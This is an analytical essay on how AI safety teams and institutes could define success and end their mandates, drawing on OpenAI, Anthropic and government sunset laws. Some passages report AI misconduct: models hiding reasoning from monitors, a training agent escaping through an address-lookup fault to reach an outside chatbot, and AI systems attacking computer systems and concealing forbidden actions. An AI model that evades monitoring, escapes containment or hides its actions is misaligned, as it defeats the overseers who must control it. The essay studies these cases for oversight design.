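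The best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 81% after learning from the supervisor, and the best possible score is 90%, training has closed 70% of the gap. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks with an improved training method. Ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. With a target, this measure would have made a decent yearly milestone.

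#### The promised computing power

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on such research in total.

The promise was ambiguous. It could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips for four years, or a fifth of one year's computing at the 2023 level spread over four years, which would be 5% of the 2023 total each year. If the company's capacity then tripled, the team's share would be about 7% on the first reading and under 2% on the second, and OpenAI could say it had kept the promise in either case.

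The team seems to have received less computing power than OpenAI promised, on any natural reading of the promise. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised amount.

#### How the team ended

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier, but said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike, however, wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply across the company.

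The team closed without completing its goal. Its four-year term would have run until July 2027, and nobody at OpenAI claimed to have solved the problem early. Two and a half years later, in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

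### Could the goal have failed?

OpenAI put its only test of success in a footnote, which said that solving the problem would include providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". This was better than no test because it made outsiders the judges. In the same footnote, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help others plan if it fell short of very high confidence.

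But nobody could have determined when the community was convinced. In 2023, some machine learning researchers thought superintelligence was a fantasy, and no evidence could have persuaded them that anyone had aligned it. Some safety researchers thought the problem would take decades and would have distrusted any solution that arrived in four years. Among other experts, OpenAI could have found enough who were satisfied to announce success, and its critics could have found enough who were doubtful to deny it.

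Anthropic set itself a much smaller goal in February 2026. It wanted an in-house method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The table compares the two goals using the six parts of a usable criterion.

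| Part | Superalignment | Anthropic's jailbreak goal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Core technical challenges, with no list of them | Jailbreaks found |
| Population | AI much smarter than people, which did not yet exist | Safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons |
| Threshold | A convinced community, with no share or panel named | At least as good as all bounty participants together |
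| Period | Four years, to July 2027 | By 1 January 2027 |
| Evidence | Unspecified evidence and arguments | A report comparing in-house findings with the bounty's |
| Search effort | Tests on deliberately misaligned models, with no required detection rate | The bounty hunters' own efforts, as a yardstick |

Anthropic set a goal that it could clearly fail to meet, and said at the start that it was only moderately confident of success. The goal still left some room for judgement, because someone had to decide which set of findings was "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic graded its own work. The comparison Anthropic describes used bounties on its biological weapons safeguards, although the goal also covered chemical weapons.

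The larger problem is that the goal covers so little. Anthropic wanted the new method partly to prepare for government-backed attackers, and beating several hundred bounty hunters is only a first step towards that. Superalignment had the opposite weakness, because its goal was very important but nobody could measure whether the team had met it.

OpenAI could have kept its large goal and set a test that it could fail. For example, in July 2023 it could have named 40 researchers, including known sceptics, and agreed to ask them each year whether a stated set of problems had been solved. Success might have required 30 of them to say yes. The panel could still have been wrong, but OpenAI would have had to publish its answer.

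### The teams that came after

OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to publish more freely and be more independent. On leaving, he wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. Heads of closing teams rarely say publicly, as he did, that their team's aim is unmet. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the other members around the company.

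OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Its job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI moved the team's few members to other teams, made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, and described the change as routine reorganization. The team could not have finished its job, because explaining a mission is ongoing work, but OpenAI could reasonably have decided that this work no longer needed a separate team.

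Other companies have made similar changes. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the staff to the group building generative AI products, saying it wanted them closer to that work. Google gave much the same reason in April 2024 when it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind.

There is a good argument for moving safety researchers into development teams. A separate safety team may learn about a product too late to change it, while researchers who work with its developers can influence its design. Alignment research continued at OpenAI after 2024, much as the functions of closed government agencies often continue elsewhere, and Leike took his own work to Anthropic.

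A merger can still end a safety team's goal even if everyone stays. After May 2024, no team at OpenAI publicly took on the July 2027 deadline, so outsiders had nobody to ask whether the work was on schedule. When a company merges a safety team, outsiders can check whether it names a new owner for each of the team's public goals. If it names none, it has dropped those goals.

Many teams avoid this problem by never setting an end point. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its team's work as understanding the risks of AI models and finding ways to ensure that future ones remain helpful, honest and harmless. That accurately describes an ongoing duty, but it gives the company's leaders no way to judge whether the team had a good year.

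### Attempts to define a solved problem

*The Checklist* (2024) is the best guess of Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, at what a company like Anthropic must achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. It covers three periods. In the first, developers prepare by keeping up with the leading models, largely solving alignment for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, and making those systems reliably harmless. The last task is demanding because the safeguards must hold even if the AI tries to cause harm. In the second period, AI systems do much of the remaining safety research. The third begins once AI is broadly superhuman.

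Critics replied that the plan leaves the hardest part to the second period, when people must trust AI systems to do work they cannot fully check. Others pointed out that an AI may follow instructions and still fail to do good, because the people instructing it can be mistaken or malicious.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, written by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2024, gives four conditions for solving the problem: humanity must have avoided a bad form of AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from the dangerous agents themselves. His 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it or merely handling it. A world that never built the dangerous agents might be perfectly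 safe without having solved the problem.

If a safety team's mandate ends only when someone solves alignment in Carlsmith's sense, the team cannot finish before someone builds the dangerous systems. If governments successfully banned superintelligence, the team would have to stay open indefinitely, even though nobody was building it. Its founders would do better to let the mandate end when people either solve the problem or reliably avoid it.

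Under a third standard, from a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, a company whose alignment process appears to succeed should ideally be confident that the model really is aligned. The post expresses pessimism about reaching that point in time and calls it "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". It recommends building many separate ways to catch misalignment and retraining the model when one of them does.

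The conditions vary a good deal in how well anyone could observe them.

| Condition | Could anyone observe it? |
|---|---|
| Early powerful AI stays harmless even if it tries to do harm (*The Checklist*) | Partly. Testers can order a model to attack the safeguards, but it may not attack as well as one with its own reasons |
| Humanity has avoided a bad AI takeover (Carlsmith's notes) | Only up to the present. A quiet year doesn't rule out a takeover later |
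| Someone has built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agent (Carlsmith's notes) | Largely, by testing what the agents can do |
| People can get the benefits from those agents (Carlsmith's notes) | Yes for work that people can check. An agent could hold back on other work unnoticed |
| A model that appears aligned is aligned (Anthropic) | Indirectly. Researchers can plant flaws in models and see whether the process finds them |

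The conditions that matter most for deciding whether a safety team can stop concern what AI would do given the chance. These are much harder to check than conditions about what AI can do, which are the easiest to observe.

### A finish line or a handover

Some researchers think that alignment will never be finished, because it has to be solved again for each new model. Recent models are good evidence for this view. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method that caught misbehaviour in one model may therefore miss it in the next.

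New abilities also raise the standard that safeguards must meet. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first of the company's models that it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Protections that had been adequate for earlier models were not enough for Astra.

In 2023 Leike argued that people don't have to align every future model themselves. They need to align the next generation of AI, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. If that generation is trustworthy and good at research, it can help to align the one after it. On this view, the human task ends when people can hand alignment research over to AI. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith said the key question is whether people can safely automate this research.

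A comment under *The Checklist* proposes a handover point, which its author calls an exit plan. The handover would happen once people trusted the AI systems' judgement and alignment at least as much as those of well-regarded humans, and while more than three years remained before competition forced anyone to build substantially superhuman AI. Researchers could test the first condition by comparing the AI systems' past judgements with those of respected experts, but only on questions that have since been settled. The comment's author, however, wants AI systems that make a real effort on questions that are almost impossible to check. The second condition is a forecast about rival companies, so it could look satisfied at the handover and turn out false a year later.

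The handover argument depends on how far each generation of AI can be trusted to align the next. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of aligning its successor, independently of the others. The chance that all ten of ten generations succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance over all ten, each would need about a 99.5% chance of success.

The steps may not be independent. Better AI researchers could make each later step safer, and then most of the risk would be in the first handover. But a hidden flaw in the first generation could also pass to every later one, and people might not notice it once AI systems were doing the checking.

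In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which suggests that AI is acquiring the necessary research skill. There is much less evidence that people can trust it with this work. A safety team could still treat its job as complete once it hands the work over to AI, provided that it specified beforehand what evidence of trustworthiness it would require and left somebody responsible for checking on the AI systems afterwards.

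### A clause that would stop a company competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI set a condition for ending a large part of its own work. It was concerned that the final stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

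The clause has some strengths. OpenAI wrote it years before anyone could know which company would lead, included a number and a time period, and gave the staff something to do after the ending. Most founding documents for safety institutions have none of these.

But nobody can directly observe a better-than-even chance. One forecaster might give a rival a 60% chance and another 30%, and the charter named nobody to decide between them. OpenAI could also avoid the trigger by deciding that the rival was not value-aligned or safety-conscious, and companies competing for the same customers rarely judge each other that favorably. If two rivals were equally close, the clause would provide no way to choose which one to help.

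OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. The clause has become harder to carry out as the company has taken on investors, customers and very large contracts. Competition authorities might well also object if two leading companies agreed to stop competing. A more usable version would name an outside panel, have it answer a fixed question about each leading developer every six months, and list in advance the safety practices that a rival must have. Even then, a company that didn't want to stop competing could change the charter.

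### Safety cases: finishing one model at a time

Since nobody can yet say when alignment is solved, companies have begun to use safety cases to judge only whether one model is safe enough for its next use. To make a safety case, a company starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training", breaks it into smaller claims about each protection, and gives evidence for each claim.

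In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, it added safety cases to its policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

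According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's new policy requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. Reviewers have to ask different questions at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so its own behaviour matters more. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with users who want the model to do harm, and it investigates suspicious activity after the fact.

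A safety team can therefore use a safety case to define when its work on a single decision is complete. Once reviewers accept the case for staff use of a model, that review is finished, and a new model or a wider use starts another. This lets the team avoid both an impossible search for a final solution and a vague promise to keep working on safety.

An escape in September 2026 shows why it helps to divide a claim into parts. On 20 September, an AI agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. The incident would have disproved a claim that the model could not reach the internet, supported a claim that monitors would quickly catch an escape, and cast doubt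 on a claim that staff could promptly stop the model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. Its newer control system should stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which anyone with access could test by timing it.

Without such claims, it can be hard to decide on principle when to end a pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company had put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. An optimist and a pessimist could disagree about whether the same results were enough. If the company writes the required evidence into a safety case before the run, they can at least argue about the requirement before either knows the results.

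A safety case can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. AI companies face a similar temptation to assume a model is safe when it is ready to sell and its predecessor caused no disaster. They can also loosen the rules behind a safety case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list that includes Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

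Reviewers can guard against the Nimrod mistake by asking for the strongest argument that the model is unsafe and recording why they rejected it. They should also state what later observation would cancel their approval. For a model used by staff, that might be one confirmed attempt by the model to switch off a monitor.

### How a research team changes its aims

Most teams change direction without closing. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, did so over the past year. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim was once to fully understand how the models work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. The team now puts more of its effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

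He gives several reasons. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, so the company needs ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking", and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. The team continues to do basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

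Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Developments in the work itself probably explain these changes better than goal displacement does. Anthropic's team named the developments behind its decision, several of which are public, and a team at a rival company had reached much the same view. That agreement is only modest evidence, because researchers in a small field read each other's work and can follow the same fashion. Goal displacement remains possible, because full understanding was proving very difficult and a team that swaps a hard aim for an easier one can report success sooner.

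A safety team that switches from trying to fully understand a particular model to investigating incidents replaces an enormous but finite task with an ongoing one. Urgent cases can easily crowd out slower research that might have prevented them, so a company that makes this switch should decide how much time to reserve for that research.

Lindsey's time limits at least let outsiders check for results. By June 2028, 18 months after his update, Anthropic should be able to name monitoring tools it uses or training methods it changed because of this research, or incidents the team explained correctly. If it can name hardly any, the new aim will have failed by its own standard.

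## Choosing what ends a mandate: a date, an event or a measured threshold

Meeting a success criterion doesn't end a mandate by itself. The AI Security Institute could meet every criterion set for it and carry on for years, because nobody would have to act on the result. Whoever writes a mandate also has to choose a trigger for ending it, and decide what happens if nobody acts on that trigger.

Governments have tried ending mandates on a set date, after a specified event and at a measured threshold. A date is simple to apply because nobody has to judge whether it has arrived. An event, such as the opening of a new regulator, is closer to a real reason for closing an institution, but someone has to define it and declare that it has happened. A measured threshold can track the danger itself, if the danger can be measured.

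### Texas: a date with a review attached

Since 1977, Texas law has set dates on which state agencies cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 134 bodies on the current schedule. For those due in 2027, the process runs as follows:

1. By September 2025, each agency sends the commission an evaluation of itself.
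2. The commission's staff examine the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing on the report and votes at a later meeting.
4. In February 2027 the commission reports its decisions to the legislature.
5. Legislators consider a bill for each agency by June 2027. They can change it like any other bill, and the governor can veto it.
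6. If no bill becomes law, the agency loses its mandate but may take up to a year to finish its business, with its powers intact.

The whole process takes about 21 months. That is a small part of a 12-year term but would be more than half of the three years first proposed for CAISI.

The Texas Sunset Act lists 15 matters for the reviewers to consider. These bear most directly on whether an agency should exist:

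- what problem or need the agency was meant to address, and how far it has done so
- whether a less restrictive or different method could protect or serve the public adequately
- how far its work overlaps with that of other agencies, and whether they could merge programmes
- whether the state needs the things the agency does beyond its statutory duties
- whether abolishing it would bring federal intervention or lose federal money

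The other ten are mostly about how well the agency runs. They cover its efficiency, its powers over fees and penalties, its handling of complaints, public involvement in its rules, its compliance with laws on employment, privacy and purchasing, conflicts of interest, open records, the reports it must write, cybersecurity and its use of AI.

Under the Texas act, reviewers ask about the problem an agency was created to solve, a question that founders of AI institutes tend to leave out. But the act gives no thresholds or weights for the 15 matters reviewers must consider, so two honest reviewers could agree that an agency had solved most of its problem and still disagree about closing it. When reviewing a regulator, they also ask whether its performance measures suit its goals. That question would be useful for an AI institute that measures its performance by counting test reports.

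#### What the Texas numbers mean

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their work (about 9%).

These rates are easy to misread. An agency reviewed every 12 years since 1977 has had about four reviews, so there are far more reviews than bodies. If the average body had three reviews, the 603 reviews would cover 201 bodies, and the 42 abolitions would be 21% of them. Some reviews also could not have led to abolition, because river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution are exempt from it, and legislators sometimes order a review of a single topic. The count gives a small programme the same weight as a large department, and it can't include agencies that improved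 because they feared the review.

Texas ended 96 bodies through sunset review over 48 years, which is two a year, or about 1.5% of a list of 134. Lewis found that about 3.8% of postwar federal agencies ended each year without any such process. The comparison is rough because the Texas list has changed size and the 96 endings exclude any that happened outside sunset review. Still, these figures don't suggest that an expiry date makes an agency especially likely to end.

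Texas mostly uses the process to reform agencies. Since 2001 the legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations for new law. The commission estimated that its 2025 round would save about $135 million net over five years, nearly all of it from moving prisoners into rehabilitation programmes faster.

The Texas Lottery Commission closed on 1 September 2025, after legislators declined to pass either of the bills that would have continued it. Reviewers had found that it was passive in critical parts of its work. Texas still has a lottery because a separate law moved it to the licensing department and gave it its own end date, in 2029.

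#### When the deadline becomes leverage

When an institution will expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, they can hold up the renewal bill to win concessions on unrelated issues. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire along with four boards that license psychologists, counsellors and similar professions. Nobody had argued that doctors no longer needed licences, but Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, wanted the House to act on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The Senate held back a bill that would have extended the boards, the regular session ended without it, and the governor had to call a special session to keep them from expiring.

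The economist Fred McChesney argued that politicians can gain from threatening to take something away, because the people who would lose it will pay to keep it. Rebecca Kysar, a tax lawyer, applied this to tax breaks that expire every year or two. Each expiry gives companies a reason to hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns, which gives legislators a reason never to make the tax break permanent. An AI institute with an expiry date would face a related problem, because developers who disliked its testing would know when to lobby and would only need to delay its renewal.

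Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that roughly a third of these states, unlike Texas, had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and most of the bodies that closed were minor.

Research on the effects of sunset provisions is thin and mixed. In 2015, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years in which an American state had stopped licensing an occupation. Legislatures often kept a licence after their own reviewers had recommended ending it. In 2012, Russell Sobel and John Dove compared the fifty states' procedures for reviewing regulations and found that sunset provisions were among the few features associated with less regulation. But their study covered rules, not agencies, and states that dislike regulation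 may be more likely to adopt sunsets. Neither study shows whether the bodies that closed had finished their work.

Colorado's funeral homes illustrate the risk of ending a mandate too early. The state let its licensing of funeral directors lapse in 1983. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the town of Penrose, and the following year Colorado passed a law to restore licensing. For forty years the state had no regular check on who could enter the trade, though licensing might not have stopped a dishonest owner.

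### A date with no test: the 2015 cyber act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. It limits their legal liability for doing so and exempts what they share from public records requests. Congress set the law to expire after ten years. The law required officials to report on how the sharing worked, but it did not require a formal review before Congress voted on renewal.

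Congress then missed the date. The table uses the periods given in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

| End date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act lapsed for six weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed again, for three days |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress moved the date before it arrived |
| 11 December 2026 | No renewal by the end of November |

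A stopgap spending bill made the latest extension, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The act now expires on the same day as government funding. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that a senator on the committee that writes spending bills expected yet another stopgap, lasting until February or March. If that bill extends the cyber act, as earlier ones did, the act will get its fifth end date in under eighteen months.

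An end date gives one well-placed objector a great deal of power, even over a law that hardly anyone involved wants to end. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked for another ten years, that the House put a ten-year extension in its defence bill, and that the administration's cyber officials want a simple extension. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with provisions to restrain a federal cybersecurity agency that he accuses of threatening free speech. The Senate's defence bill has no extension.

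The stopgaps also wasted the main benefit of a sunset, the chance to reconsider the law. Before the first lapse, members of Congress had proposed bills to revise the act. The extension that followed changed only its expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains. Experts have since told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the act is hard to use for threats specific to AI because it predates generative models, a problem that a review after ten years should catch.

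So far the lapses seem to have done limited harm. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that companies kept sharing during the first lapse, although they had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of security companies that exchange threat data, has seen little change in sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to cover the gap retroactively, as it did with the February extension, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

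Congress can restore a lapsed legal protection retroactively, but if a safety institute's mandate lapsed for six weeks, renewing it retroactively would not replace the testing missed in that time.

### A date that was met: the Resolution Trust Corporation

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in August 1989 to deal with hundreds of failed savings and loans, lenders that specialized in home mortgages. The corporation closed or sold the lenders, paid their insured depositors and disposed of the lenders' assets. The law gave it until the end of 1996. In 1993 Congress brought the date forward by a year, and the corporation closed on 31 December 1995. It had dealt with 747 lenders that held about $394 billion in assets.

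The date worked because the job was finite and anyone could count what remained. Congress also set a separate date after which the corporation would take no new cases. It postponed that date more than once, from 1992 to mid-1995, because lenders kept failing. After that, another federal insurance fund handled new failures, so the corporation could spend its last six months clearing the cases it already had. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, was ready to take over the unsold assets, so the corporation could close on time without abandoning part of the work.

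From April 1992 to December 1993, Congress left the corporation without money to close more lenders, while insolvent lenders kept losing money. Critics also accused it of selling property too cheaply. A body that must shut down by a fixed date has a reason to finish fast, and it may do the last part of the job badly.

Most AI safety work doesn't involve a fixed set of models, because new ones keep arriving, but parts of it do. If an institute had to retest forty models already in public use against a newly discovered attack, it could have a deadline for accepting models, a later deadline for finishing the tests, and a named body to take over any that were left.

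### Events, and who declares them

An event may be a clearer trigger than a date, since it can be what makes the mandate unnecessary, but those who hold the mandate can prolong it if they also decide when the event has happened. In August 1914 the British Parliament gave the government emergency powers for as long as the war with Germany continued. The fighting stopped in November 1918, but Parliament then let the government choose the legal date for the end of the war, and ministers chose 31 August 1921.

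Two American provisions, both in the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces, show better and worse ways to set the end of a mandate. A 1997 law removes Amtrak, the national passenger railway, from the list of bodies that must have an inspector general (an internal watchdog), starting the fiscal year after the first one in which it gets no federal subsidy. Anyone can check the subsidy in the budget, and Congress need not vote again. Amtrak still has an inspector general because it has continued to receive the subsidy.

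A 2014 law required the inspector general for the Commission on Civil Rights to complete its pending investigations and certify to Congress that it had done so, after which its office would close. This criterion suited a short, known list of cases. But the office itself decided when the cases were complete, so it could have avoided closing by keeping one open.

The most natural event to end an AI institute's mandate would be a regulator taking over its testing. A government could pass a law creating the regulator and never fund it, so the mandate must require more than the law's passage. It might end once the regulator has legal power to demand models, has hired thirty technical staff and has completed tests of three new models. The institute and the regulator would overlap for a while, which costs money but avoids a gap in testing.

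### A measured threshold: the inspector for Afghanistan

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to audit US spending on rebuilding the country. Under the original law, the office would close 180 days after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million. This was a sensible measure because an auditor's work depends on how much money is left, and agencies already kept the accounts. The threshold was also strict, at less than 0.2% of the $144.7 billion that Congress had appropriated by mid-2021, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025).

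The threshold never closed the office. In August 2021 American troops left and the Afghan government collapsed, which most people would have taken as the end of reconstruction. But Congress then appropriated about $3.47 billion more for Afghanistan, largely for humanitarian and development aid. That money was worth auditing because some of it could reach the Taliban. The threshold kept the office open to do this, whereas a trigger tied to the end of the war would have closed it.

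After the collapse, the State Department and the US aid agency questioned whether the new aid was "reconstruction", and so whether SIGAR had authority over it. SIGAR's statute defined the word broadly enough to cover any assistance to Afghanistan. The same definition determined which money counted towards the threshold, so a narrower reading would have reduced the office's work and brought its closure closer. SIGAR was also the main compiler of the spending figures. Both sides therefore had an interest in how the money was counted, though I have seen no sign that either falsified the count.

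Congress amended SIGAR's law in 2009 to make hiring easier. SIGAR posted a plan for its own sunset in June 2024, and that December Congress replaced the threshold with a closing date of 31 January 2026. The office published its final audit in December 2025, as its statute required, and Modern War Institute records that SIGAR closed as scheduled.

The change from a threshold to a date gave the staff more notice. They had a little over thirteen months, instead of 180 days starting at a time nobody could predict. But a date can also be a way to get rid of an awkward auditor. In October 2006, a short provision in a defence bill set a closing date a year away for SIGAR's counterpart in Iraq, whose findings had embarrassed the government. After newspapers reported it, Congress reversed the provision within two months.

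SIGAR's threshold measured how much work remained and was not meant to show that the work had succeeded. By the office's own count, at least $26 billion had been wasted. A test of remaining work suits a standing duty like SIGAR's, and an AI institute that supervises a research fund could copy the threshold almost word for word.

The number of models developers submit would be a bad test for closing an institute that examines models. If the institute had to close when developers sent it fewer than three new models in a year, they could close it by sending none. This is a realistic worry, because developers withheld models from AISI in September 2026. The test should count the models developers release, whether or not they submit them.

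#### Thresholds and luck

Most measures of AI safety fluctuate by chance, so an institute could meet its threshold for closing while the true rate of violations is still too high. Suppose an institute closes the first time a yearly test shows violations below a set rate. If the true rate is above that level, but each year has an independent one-in-ten chance of a passing result through sampling luck, the chance of closing wrongly within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Requiring passes in two consecutive years lowers that chance to about 8%.

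Requiring two passes also delays a justified closure by at least a year. The delay seems reasonable when the threshold ends the whole mandate, but unnecessary when it only starts a review, because the reviewers can check whether the result was due to chance. The drafters should also decide what happens if the measure gets worse again during the notice period. A simple rule would be to stop the countdown and start again.

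### The theory of temporary laws

Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Madison replied that property and contracts would be insecure if laws kept expiring. He also thought it fair to assume that people who leave a law in place accept it. Legal scholars still make much the same arguments.

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is the best-known modern defence of temporary laws. A permanent law is hard to pass and easy to keep, because opponents fight it knowing they may never get another chance. A temporary law is often easier to pass, since doubters will accept a trial, but its supporters have to win the political fight again at each renewal. Gersen thinks this trade-off is worthwhile when legislators face a newly recognized risk and expect to learn much more about it soon, because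 they can act early, avoid locking in a panicked first response, and decide again with better information. AI fits this description very well.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. An experimental law applies for a limited time, often to only some people or places, so that officials can compare results and decide whether to extend it to everyone. She defends both as ways to regulate new technology, provided they are properly evaluated. She answers the objection that they reduce legal certainty by arguing that people know the end date from the start. A government following her advice might require half of the eligible developers to do one form of pre-release testing for two years, then compare how often users found serious faults in the two groups' products.

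Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) argues instead that laws should normally be permanent. She objects to the lobbying, and also to the way expiry dates can hide a law's true cost. The large American tax cuts of 2001 were set to expire after ten years mainly to satisfy the Senate's budget rules, and Congress later made most of them permanent. Emily Berman concluded in 2013 that expiry dates had helped the original counterterrorism laws to pass, but that the searching review that was supposed to follow mostly didn't happen.

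Gersen and Kysar disagree mainly about whether legislators use the end date to learn, as Gersen argues, or to bargain, as Kysar argues. The cyber act is good evidence for Kysar's view. Texas partly supports Gersen's, because staff there must study the agency and publish their findings before anyone votes, although the medical board shows that bargaining can still follow. I think an end date is of little use without a compulsory review.

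### What happens if nobody acts

A trigger's default matters only when the people in charge fail to decide, but the cyber act shows that this happens often. Suppose closing an institute that is still needed would do ten times as much harm as continuing one that isn't, and let *p* be the chance that the institute is still needed. The expected harm is 10*p* if it closes by default and 1 − *p* if it continues. Closing is the better default only when 10*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%.

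Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the calculation leaves out how the default changes behaviour. An institute that continues by default has little reason to prove its worth, and legislators have little reason to examine it. This is the strongest argument for automatic expiry, and it explains why agencies in Texas that legislators would otherwise ignore get serious attention.

A compromise would keep most of that pressure. If the date passed without a decision, the institute could continue for one more year on the same budget, with no new duties, while the reviewers' report went to a public hearing. If legislators still hadn't acted by the end of that year, it would close. This would have prevented both lapses of the cyber act. A determined opponent could still block a decision at both deadlines, but everyone else would have a year to notice that the first had been missed.

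### Combining triggers

A charter will usually need more than one trigger, because each fails in a different way. Closing an institute on a set date or when it passes a threshold, whichever comes first, guards against its staying open too long. Requiring both guards better against closing too early, but the institute might never close if the threshold proves impossible to measure. For serious dangers, a good compromise is to have either the date or the threshold start a review, and to end the mandate only by a recorded decision.

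The table applies this to the duties that AI safety institutions most often have.

| Kind of duty | Suitable trigger | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a standard or toolkit | Publication, with a deadline that starts a review if missed | The duty ends on publication |
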